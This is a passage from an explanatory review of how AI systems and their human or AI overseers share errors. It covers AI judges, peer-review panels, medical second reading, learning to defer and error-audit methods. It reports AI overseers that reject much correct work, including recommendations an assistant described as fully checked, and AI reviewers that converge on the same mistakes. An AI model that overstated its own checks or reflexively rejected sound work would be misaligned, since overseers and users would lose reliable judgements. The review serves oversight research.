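|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

The instruction-tuned versions were more alike in every pairing. The unusual design was associated with lower similarity to Llama and Mistral, but Goel and colleagues doubt that changing the design alone would make models' errors diverse. The comparison is only suggestive because it included so few models.

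The same pattern appears among much stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation among the frontier models hardly changed after adjusting for how difficult the small models found each pair.

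Hossain and colleagues also trained three small models with a form of reinforcement learning to see whether this would make their errors more alike. The correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that kind of training doesn't seem to explain by itself why the frontier models make similar errors.

However, mistakes in the answer key might explain much of it. When the key is wrong, judges that choose the better answer are all marked wrong, so they appear to share an error. This happens most often to accurate judges. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, two judges that appear 92% accurate would have an error correlation of about 0.43, while two that appear 65% accurate would have one of about 0.02. The correlation between one judge of each kind would be about 0.09, close to the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues found between frontier and small models.

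Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels had little effect on the correlation, but that result was for the small models, where this calculation also predicts little effect. Experts could settle the question by rechecking the pairs that all the frontier judges got wrong.

Kohli's panel raises the same problem. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these, the judges reported a contradiction between two sentences but the reference labels did not. The judges may all have misread the sentences, or applied a stricter definition of contradiction than the people who wrote the labels.

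### Learning from another model's labels

An overseer's labels can also be used to train the model it oversees. Goel and colleagues repeated Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment with newer models, pairing four small supervisors with three larger students trained on their labels, on 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors (correlation −0.85 between similarity and gain). The correlation was still −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student.

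On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on labels from supervisors that were 79.2% accurate. Goel and colleagues then split the test questions according to whether the supervisor was right and whether the same student would have been right after training on correct answers:

| Supervisor | Student trained on correct answers | Accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels |
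|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | About 12% |

The first row suggests that students can overcome many of their supervisor's mistakes when they have the relevant knowledge themselves. In the second row, the students must have learned from the supervisor. When neither model had the answer, training rarely helped. Most of the 12% is probably chance, since retraining on different examples changed about a tenth of the answers.

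These results don't prove that making a supervisor less similar to its student would help. Similarity depended mostly on the task, so something else about the tasks could explain the larger gains. Goel and colleagues also left out three weaker supervisors after finding that their labels made students worse on some tasks, so having different weaknesses isn't enough to improve the student.

### Panels of AI peer reviewers

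Peer review of research papers is a harder test, because reviewers have to decide what to look for. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, then compared the models' reviews with the conferences' human reviews.

Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another person's did. But the combined scores of all eight models predicted human scores only as well as the combined scores of 2.4 to 3.0 people. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Even together, the eight models left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

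Discussion didn't correct the errors. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), after the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to people's scores. Nine AI models then took the role of final decision-maker. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human ones. The conference had based its decision on those human reviews, which could explain some of the difference.

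Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and telling models not to conform. None both made the models' judgements independent again and improved the panel's scores. A remedy that only makes reviewers disagree more can add noise without adding information.

Human judgement was the standard throughout, so the count of missed weaknesses gave no credit for correct criticisms that only the AI reviewers made. If the models had all given lower scores because of a real flaw that people overlooked, those scores would also have counted as a shared error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, reports that criticisms raised only by AI were mostly correct and well supported.

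The same study found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two people did (20.9% compared with 3.4%). But an AI reviewer repeated a person's points only slightly more often than another person did (27.1% compared with 25.8%, on a different measure). Adding one AI reviewer to a group of people may therefore add as many new points as adding another person, but a second AI reviewer would probably add fewer.

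Researchers can avoid relying on human judgement by planting errors for AI systems to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. Combining the systems' findings is more useful here than combining scores because only one system has to notice an error, although Litvak didn't count false alarms. All seven errors that every system missed involved information that Litvak had deleted from a paper. A human reviewer who knows what such a paper should report might notice that information was missing, but the experiment didn't include human reviewers.

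### Are AI reviews better than experts' reviews?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about AI reviewers. They collected 134 reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to give detailed advice. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and GPT-5.5 compared the reviews without being told which were human. It preferred the AI reviews on every criterion. Their rate of incorrect claims was about a third that of the human reviews. Former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the AI reviews.

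In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) objects that AI models think alike, so an AI judge will favour AI reviews. Li also objects that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. Li cites *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, in which Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers agreed with each other excessively and that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores AI reviewers gave it.

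King and Worthington anticipated some of this. They chose a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge simply preferred AI prose, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. These checks are good evidence that style alone doesn't explain the result, but they are less useful for detecting flaws that both models miss. If Claude overlooked a flaw in a paper, checking the claims in its review wouldn't reveal the omission. If the judge, GPT-5.5, didn't recognise the flaw either, it would have no reason to mark Claude's review down, and might even mark down a human review that raised it.

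*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas et al., 2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference that added an AI review to the human reviews of nearly 23,000 papers. Survey respondents, who knew the papers, preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a person would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

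An AI review could easily be better than any single human review even if a panel of AI reviewers is worse than a panel of people. King and Worthington compared individual reviews and didn't measure the collective effects of switching to AI. A journal might benefit from replacing one of its three reviewers with a model, but might lose many of the criticisms that only people make if it replaced all three.

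### Overseers that reject correct work

AI overseers can also fail by rejecting too much. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published in leading journals. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews. When the researchers planted a serious flaw in each article, the models detected it only 17.0% to 60.5% of the time. Published articles can have flaws, so some of the harsh verdicts may have been fair. But readers learn little about a paper from a verdict of "major revision" if the model gives it to almost everything, as at least one of the four did.

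Chen and colleagues studied false rejections more directly. They wrote 19 tasks in which an AI assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations met every requirement and half broke one. Five AI overseers saw each recommendation along with customer reviews. When a recommendation broke a requirement, one of the reviews always exposed the error. The researchers varied only how the assistant described its work, from no description to a long account in which it claimed to have checked every requirement.

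The overseers caught 99% to 100% of the errors however much the assistant claimed to have checked, but with the long account, their rate of rejecting correct recommendations rose from 39% to 60%. The worst model went from 58% to 96% and was almost as confident when wrong as when right. Two Claude Opus models changed much less.

The way the researchers presented the evidence caused some of the false rejections. The customer reviews didn't name the restaurant, and the overseers gave this as a reason in about 60% of false rejections. Labelling each review with its restaurant removed that complaint and, when the account was longest, cut the false rejection rate by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models. Their rates still rose as the account grew longer, though. In many of the remaining false rejections, the overseer treated a requirement that no review had confirmed as one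 the restaurant had failed.

An overseer like this has a conditional miss rate close to zero but can still be of little use. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. At the rates for unlabelled reviews, the overseers would reject all 50, along with about 370 correct ones if the assistant gave no account of its work and about 570 if it gave a detailed account. In the second case, staff who rechecked the rejections would find more than 11 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the overseer would save them little work.

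The near-perfect detection rate also depends on how easy the errors were to find. Every task included a customer review that contradicted the wrong recommendation, so an overseer could catch the error without knowing anything that the assistant didn't. None of the 19 tasks tested a mistake that the overseer and the assistant had both learned to make.

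## Tests of ways to reduce shared errors

If an AI system's answer misleads overseers, one remedy is to hide it until they have decided. Several of the researchers already mentioned recommend this, and it requires little beyond the overseers' time. But it may not be enough if overseers can still change their decisions after seeing the answer.

### Answering before seeing the AI

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system to help classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

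One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this didn't improve its performance. In the last block, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. If the AI's reliability of 0% in that block means that it was wrong every time, the group that formed its own view first missed 48% of the AI's errors and the other group missed 35%.

The trial is a poor guide to how many errors physicians miss in practice. It tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which may have made the physicians' first answers unreliable. People may find it harder to abandon a wrong answer once they have committed to it. With only 48 physicians, chance could also explain some of the 13-point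 gap. Comparing each physician's first and final answers would show whether they started out wrong or gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's.

An organisation can also record the overseer's first answer instead of relying on the overseer to stick to it. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the person caught 50 of the model's 100 errors when working alone but only 35 with the model's answers on screen. If a hospital recorded the first answers and sent every disagreement with the model to a colleague, the colleague would see all 50 errors. The colleague would also have to settle the 50 cases in which the person was wrong and the model was right, so one case in ten would need a second person.

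Explanations and warnings are meant to make people more critical of the answers they see. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested both on 92 radiologists, who each judged 15 sets of mammograms. The researchers deliberately made 8 of the 30 AI suggestions wrong. Some radiologists could open a heat map of the suspicious areas, and some could also see which features had supposedly led to the suggestion. In a second experiment, some watched a video about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whatever explanations or warnings they had received.

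The pilot had seven groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. A radiologist drew the heat maps by hand, and a real system's explanations might be more useful or more misleading.

### Telling the overseer who made the first reading

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues tested whether knowing where an answer came from helps (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 2026). Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was an AI system or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random for each case. The second readers could see the first reader's marks and, in a random half of cases, knew whether a person or the AI had made them.

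The second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the AI or a person had read the case first, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. These rates match 84 and 60 out of 440 readings, so they appear to be percentages of all readings, not of errors. They also appear to combine cases read first by the AI with cases read first by a person, so some of the increase may have come from readers knowing that the first reader was a colleague.

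The study's full counts show how well the second readers did at each part of the job. Each reading here is one radiologist's decision about one breast:

| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader was right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 303 (96%) |
| Correctly cleared the breast | 998 | 943 (94%) |

The second reader therefore also missed 62% of the cancers that the first reading had overlooked, even though some of these radiologists knew whether the first reading came from the AI. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Most of that difference involved false alarms, some of which were easy to reject. Readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcifications, but only 21% of those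 about harmless masses. The AI's errors may therefore have been easier to correct for reasons unrelated to how critically people treated it.

Scepticism also led the second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, while they dismissed none that a person had correctly marked. Seven of these dismissals happened when the readers knew that the AI had gone first and six when they didn't, so disclosure doesn't seem to have caused them. The final decisions detected 85.2% of cancers when the AI went first and 90.7% when a person did.

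An experiment on teachers found that an AI label can make people less critical. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10 and told them that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system. The work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out.

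When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, their distance from the fair grade was 22% larger with the AI label. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The checklist makes shared difficulty an unlikely explanation for the result.

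Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. Their evidence is weak, because the teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own grade, and they rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the grading was harsh or lenient.

The two experiments made different comparisons. The radiologists either knew or didn't know who had gone first, whereas every teacher had a label and only its content varied. A plausible explanation for the different results is that the radiologists knew what to expect from the machine. They had seen figures for its accuracy and a page on its common failures, and had practised on ten cases. The teachers judged one grade from a system they knew nothing about. The direction of the error doesn't explain the different results, because a harsh grade, much like a false alarm, reports a fault that isn't there.

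If that explanation is right, a label helps when people know how the system tends to fail. That would also fit the weak effect of the general warnings in the video experiment. Researchers could test this by describing the system's typical errors to a random half of overseers. Even then, the label might help little with cancers that both readers overlook, because knowing who missed a tumour doesn't make it easier to see.

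### Training a model for what it adds

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible on its own. When a model will advise a person, they can instead train it to reduce the errors that remain after the person uses its advice. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) tested this for overseers who either accept a recommendation or solve the task themselves, with a training objective that included the effort of checking. The most accurate model didn't always produce the best team.

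*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* uses an objective that also accounts for trust. It assumes that people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they accept the model's answer with probability r, which falls as the model contradicts them more often on cases where they are confident:

team error rate = p × A + (1 − p) × [r × M + (1 − r) × H]

r = 1 − share of confident cases on which the model contradicts the person

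Here p is the share of cases on which the person is confident, and A is their error rate on those cases. On the remaining cases, M is the model's error rate and H is the person's.

Suppose the person is confident about half the cases and wrong on 10% of them, and would be wrong on 50% of the others if working alone. A general-purpose model is wrong on 30% of the unsure cases and contradicts the person on 20% of the confident ones, which gives the team an error rate of 22%. A specialised model is wrong on only 20% of the unsure cases, but it does worse elsewhere and so contradicts the person on 40% of the confident ones. The team's error rate falls only to 21%. If it contradicted the person on 60% of the confident cases, the team's error rate would rise to 24%, because the person would usually ignore its good advice on the unsure ones.

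The researchers tested several models on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time:

| How the model was trained | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|
| For its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Mainly for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| With the team objective | 65.0% | 70.9% |
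| Two specialised models, with one chosen for each image | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained mainly for uncertain cases was almost 9 points less accurate on its own than the standard model, yet it produced a slightly better team. However, the researchers simulated people's decisions using real data on their accuracy and confidence, so the results depend on whether people trust models as the formula assumes. The researchers also stopped training early to leave people something to contribute.

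Using two models produced the best team, but the simulated person lowered the pair's accuracy from 82.6% to 75.1%. Another drawback, for oversight, is that one of the models learns to agree with people when they feel confident, even if they are wrong. This may lead people to trust the system more, but they get no warning about their confident mistakes.

The benefit of this kind of training may shrink as models improve. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained models to classify galaxies and detect cancer in lymph nodes, and to learn when to ask a person. Training the two skills together helped most when the model had limited capacity and could get some cases right only at the expense of others. It also helped more when some errors were more harmful than others, as when a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm.

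A hospital that can't retrain commercial models can still choose the one that misses the fewest cases that its own staff also miss. To compare the models, it needs only old cases with known outcomes and a record of what its staff decided.

### Learning to defer

Another approach, called learning to defer, trains a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Under the ideal rule given in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), the system defers when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the person 80%, deferring raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If an image is so unclear that their chances are 55% and 57%, deferring adds only 2 points. The method therefore helps when the person and the model have different weaknesses, but can do little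 about cases that both find hard.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI and when to rely on clinicians. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop it, described the settings as hypothetical. The researchers used existing records, so clinicians didn't have to judge a stream of cases the AI had selected.

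*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI, the radiologists alone and the radiologists with AI help were each right about 92% of the time. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better. When it could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38% of cases went to a person.

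That seems to conflict with the conclusion of Agarwal and colleagues that few cases should go to radiologists who can see an AI's prediction. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues pooled several radiologists' readings into one, which would hide some of the mistakes that individuals make when they use AI. The 97.5% was also the best result among many designs. A version that was given only the type of finding in question, out of 14, and no information from the X-ray did just as well. The system had therefore learned who was better at each type of finding, but not how to recognise a difficult image.

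Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods sent 10% of all cases to a person, those cases included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the test images had a similar mix, collapsed lungs would make up 12% to 15% of the cases the person saw, about four times their overall share.

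Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies that a deferral system had passed on. People who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more even mix. They may have expected a balance and doubted their judgement when the same answer kept coming up. Whatever the cause, an error rate measured on ordinary cases may not apply to the cases that a system defers.

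Knowing that a model has deferred can itself affect people's decisions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did with no model. A hospital could avoid this by passing on the case without saying why, though clinicians might guess the reason if all their cases were hard.

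Some deferral systems track each expert's accuracy so they can send fewer cases to someone who is tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) warns that employers could use these records to monitor staff. It also warns that the model takes over more cases when it rates the expert as less reliable, which reduces oversight if the model is wrong.

In breast screening, the simplest version leaves low-risk mammograms to the AI. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. But no person can catch the AI's mistakes on the other two-thirds. The Norwegian records suggest that this drawback may be small, because only 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found were among the 70% of examinations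 that the AI rated least suspicious. Those records can't show how many more cancers a better check, such as another type of scan, would have found.

### Giving the overseer different information

If a case is hard because the image contains too little evidence, the overseer needs evidence from another source. In the British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 examinations for an extra review. Senior readers dismissed more than half of these after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

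That is 122 extra reviews for each additional cancer, and most took no longer than a routine reading. In a simulation with a stricter threshold, the AI would have flagged 896 examinations and reviewers would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers, at about 90 reviews each. The earlier images helped readers reject false alarms, but these reviewers never saw the cancers that the AI had failed to flag. A hospital can catch those only by using the extra information on cases that the AI has cleared.

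Clinical history can help with such cases. In the chest X-ray experiment, it made the radiologists more accurate, while the AI's predictions did not. A different type of scan, such as MRI, can reveal tumours that don't show on a mammogram at all. MRI revealed half of the known misses at Johns Hopkins, but it is too expensive to give to everyone. Choosing patients by a risk factor, such as family history, avoids relying on the AI's reading of the image.

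### Varied raters and real outcomes

When the overseer and the model have learned the same mistake, someone who hasn't learned it has to correct it. In the earlier example, where nine in ten moderators misread a piece of slang, a vote among three of them upholds a wrongful removal 97% of the time. Replacing one of the three with a speaker of the dialect, who makes the mistake only one time in ten, lowers this only to 83%, because the other two usually outvote the dialect speaker.

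The dialect speaker makes much more difference if a single objection is enough to trigger a second review. The chance that nobody objects is 73% with three ordinary moderators, but 8% with the dialect speaker among them. But the platform then has to review more removals that were right, and it needs someone who knows the dialect to settle those reviews.

The evidence that varied raters help is mostly indirect. Crowd workers rated tweets in African American English as less offensive when they knew the likely dialect, which suggests that knowing the dialect changes judgements. *Jury Learning* showed that choosing a different mix of annotators changes some decisions, but not that it makes them more accurate. Using more varied AI reviewers isn't always enough either. It was one of the six remedies that failed to make Wei and colleagues' panels both more independent and more accurate.

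Real outcomes can correct a mistake that every rater makes. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, training on true correctness worked better than training on approval. Li and Cai's analysis suggests that relatively few verified answers can be enough to choose between several groups of raters.

Outcome data are also incomplete, however. A screening programme has to wait about two years to learn which cancers it missed, and some of those cancers were not visible on the original image. A company that screens job applicants can see how well the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. A model trained only on the people it hired could keep rejecting the same kinds of good applicants, and the company would have no outcome data to reveal the mistake.

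### Planting errors and auditing random samples

An organisation that adopts any of these remedies still has to find out how many errors its own overseers miss. It can plant known errors among the cases they review, or check a random sample of their decisions. Both methods need enough errors to give a useful estimate. For a 95% interval that extends a given margin on either side, the number is roughly:

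number of model errors = 1.96² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) / margin²

If the conditional miss rate is about 30%, the organisation needs about 323 errors (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05²) to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a margin of 10 points, 81 are enough.

Planting errors is the faster way to reach that number. Suppose ten reviewers each check 100 cases a day, and one case in 200 contains a planted error. Together they will see five planted errors a day and reach 323 in 65 working days. Neely suggests that companies use such tests to set thresholds at which the machine must defer. The organisation has to remove each planted error before it does any harm, so that no patient receives a false all-clear.

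The errors should be rare, because people search differently when they expect to find something. Pesenti and colleagues describe research showing that people miss more targets in visual searches when targets appear in no more than 10% of cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists reread old Swedish mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists didn't know the proportion. They detected 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% in the original screening, but also wrongly recalled 33% of the healthy women, compared with 2%.

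The original readers were different people and had more information about the women, so the mix of cases may not explain the whole change. But a hospital that relied on such a test could greatly overestimate how many cancers its staff find in ordinary work. Six weeks later, the same radiologists read the images again with an AI's output on screen. They found 16 cancers they had missed the first time but missed 39 they had found then, and their false alarms fell by more than half. So a test with many planted errors can still show the AI's influence, as long as the same people judge the same cases with and without it.

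Planted errors should also resemble the ones the model makes. Invented errors may be easier to notice, or may fall outside the blind spots that the model and its overseers share. A hospital could instead reuse scans in which its AI missed a cancer that was found later, leaving out those where the cancer wasn't visible. This would include the hard cases, though only the ones that someone eventually discovered.

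A random audit samples the overseers' ordinary work, which avoids the problem of choosing errors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for experts to audit random samples from medical AI products already on the market. To measure joint misses, the auditors need to judge each case without seeing what the AI or the overseer decided. The overseers shouldn't know in advance which cases the auditors will check.

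Finding enough errors takes a lot of work. If a model is wrong on 5% of cases, auditors have to check about 6,500 to find 323 errors, and if it is wrong on 1%, about 32,000. In the Norwegian screening data, the AI missed a cancer in about one examination in 400, so the audit would take nearly 130,000 examinations and two years of follow-up. Auditors can save time by sampling more heavily from cases on which the model was unsure, then weighting the results to match the full caseload. But if the model is sometimes confidently wrong, a few errors among the lightly sampled cases can change the estimate substantially.

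The number also rises if some reviewers are much better than others. Suppose ten reviewers each judge about 32 of the 323 errors, and two results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.05. By the formula for correlated judges, the 323 errors then give as much information as about 127 independent ones. Giving the same ten reviewers more errors could not raise that above 200, so to match 323 independent errors the organisation would need about 26 reviewers with 32 errors each.

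A large sample can't make up for auditors who share the overseers' blind spots. If the true conditional miss rate is 30%, overseers will miss about 97 of the 323 errors. If the auditors also overlook a third of those 97, they will record 65 misses out of 291 errors, or 22%. Even after thousands of hours of auditing, the 95% interval would run from about 18% to 27%, which doesn't include the true rate. At least some of the auditors therefore need information that neither the model nor the overseers had, such as a later diagnosis or knowledge of the dialect in question.
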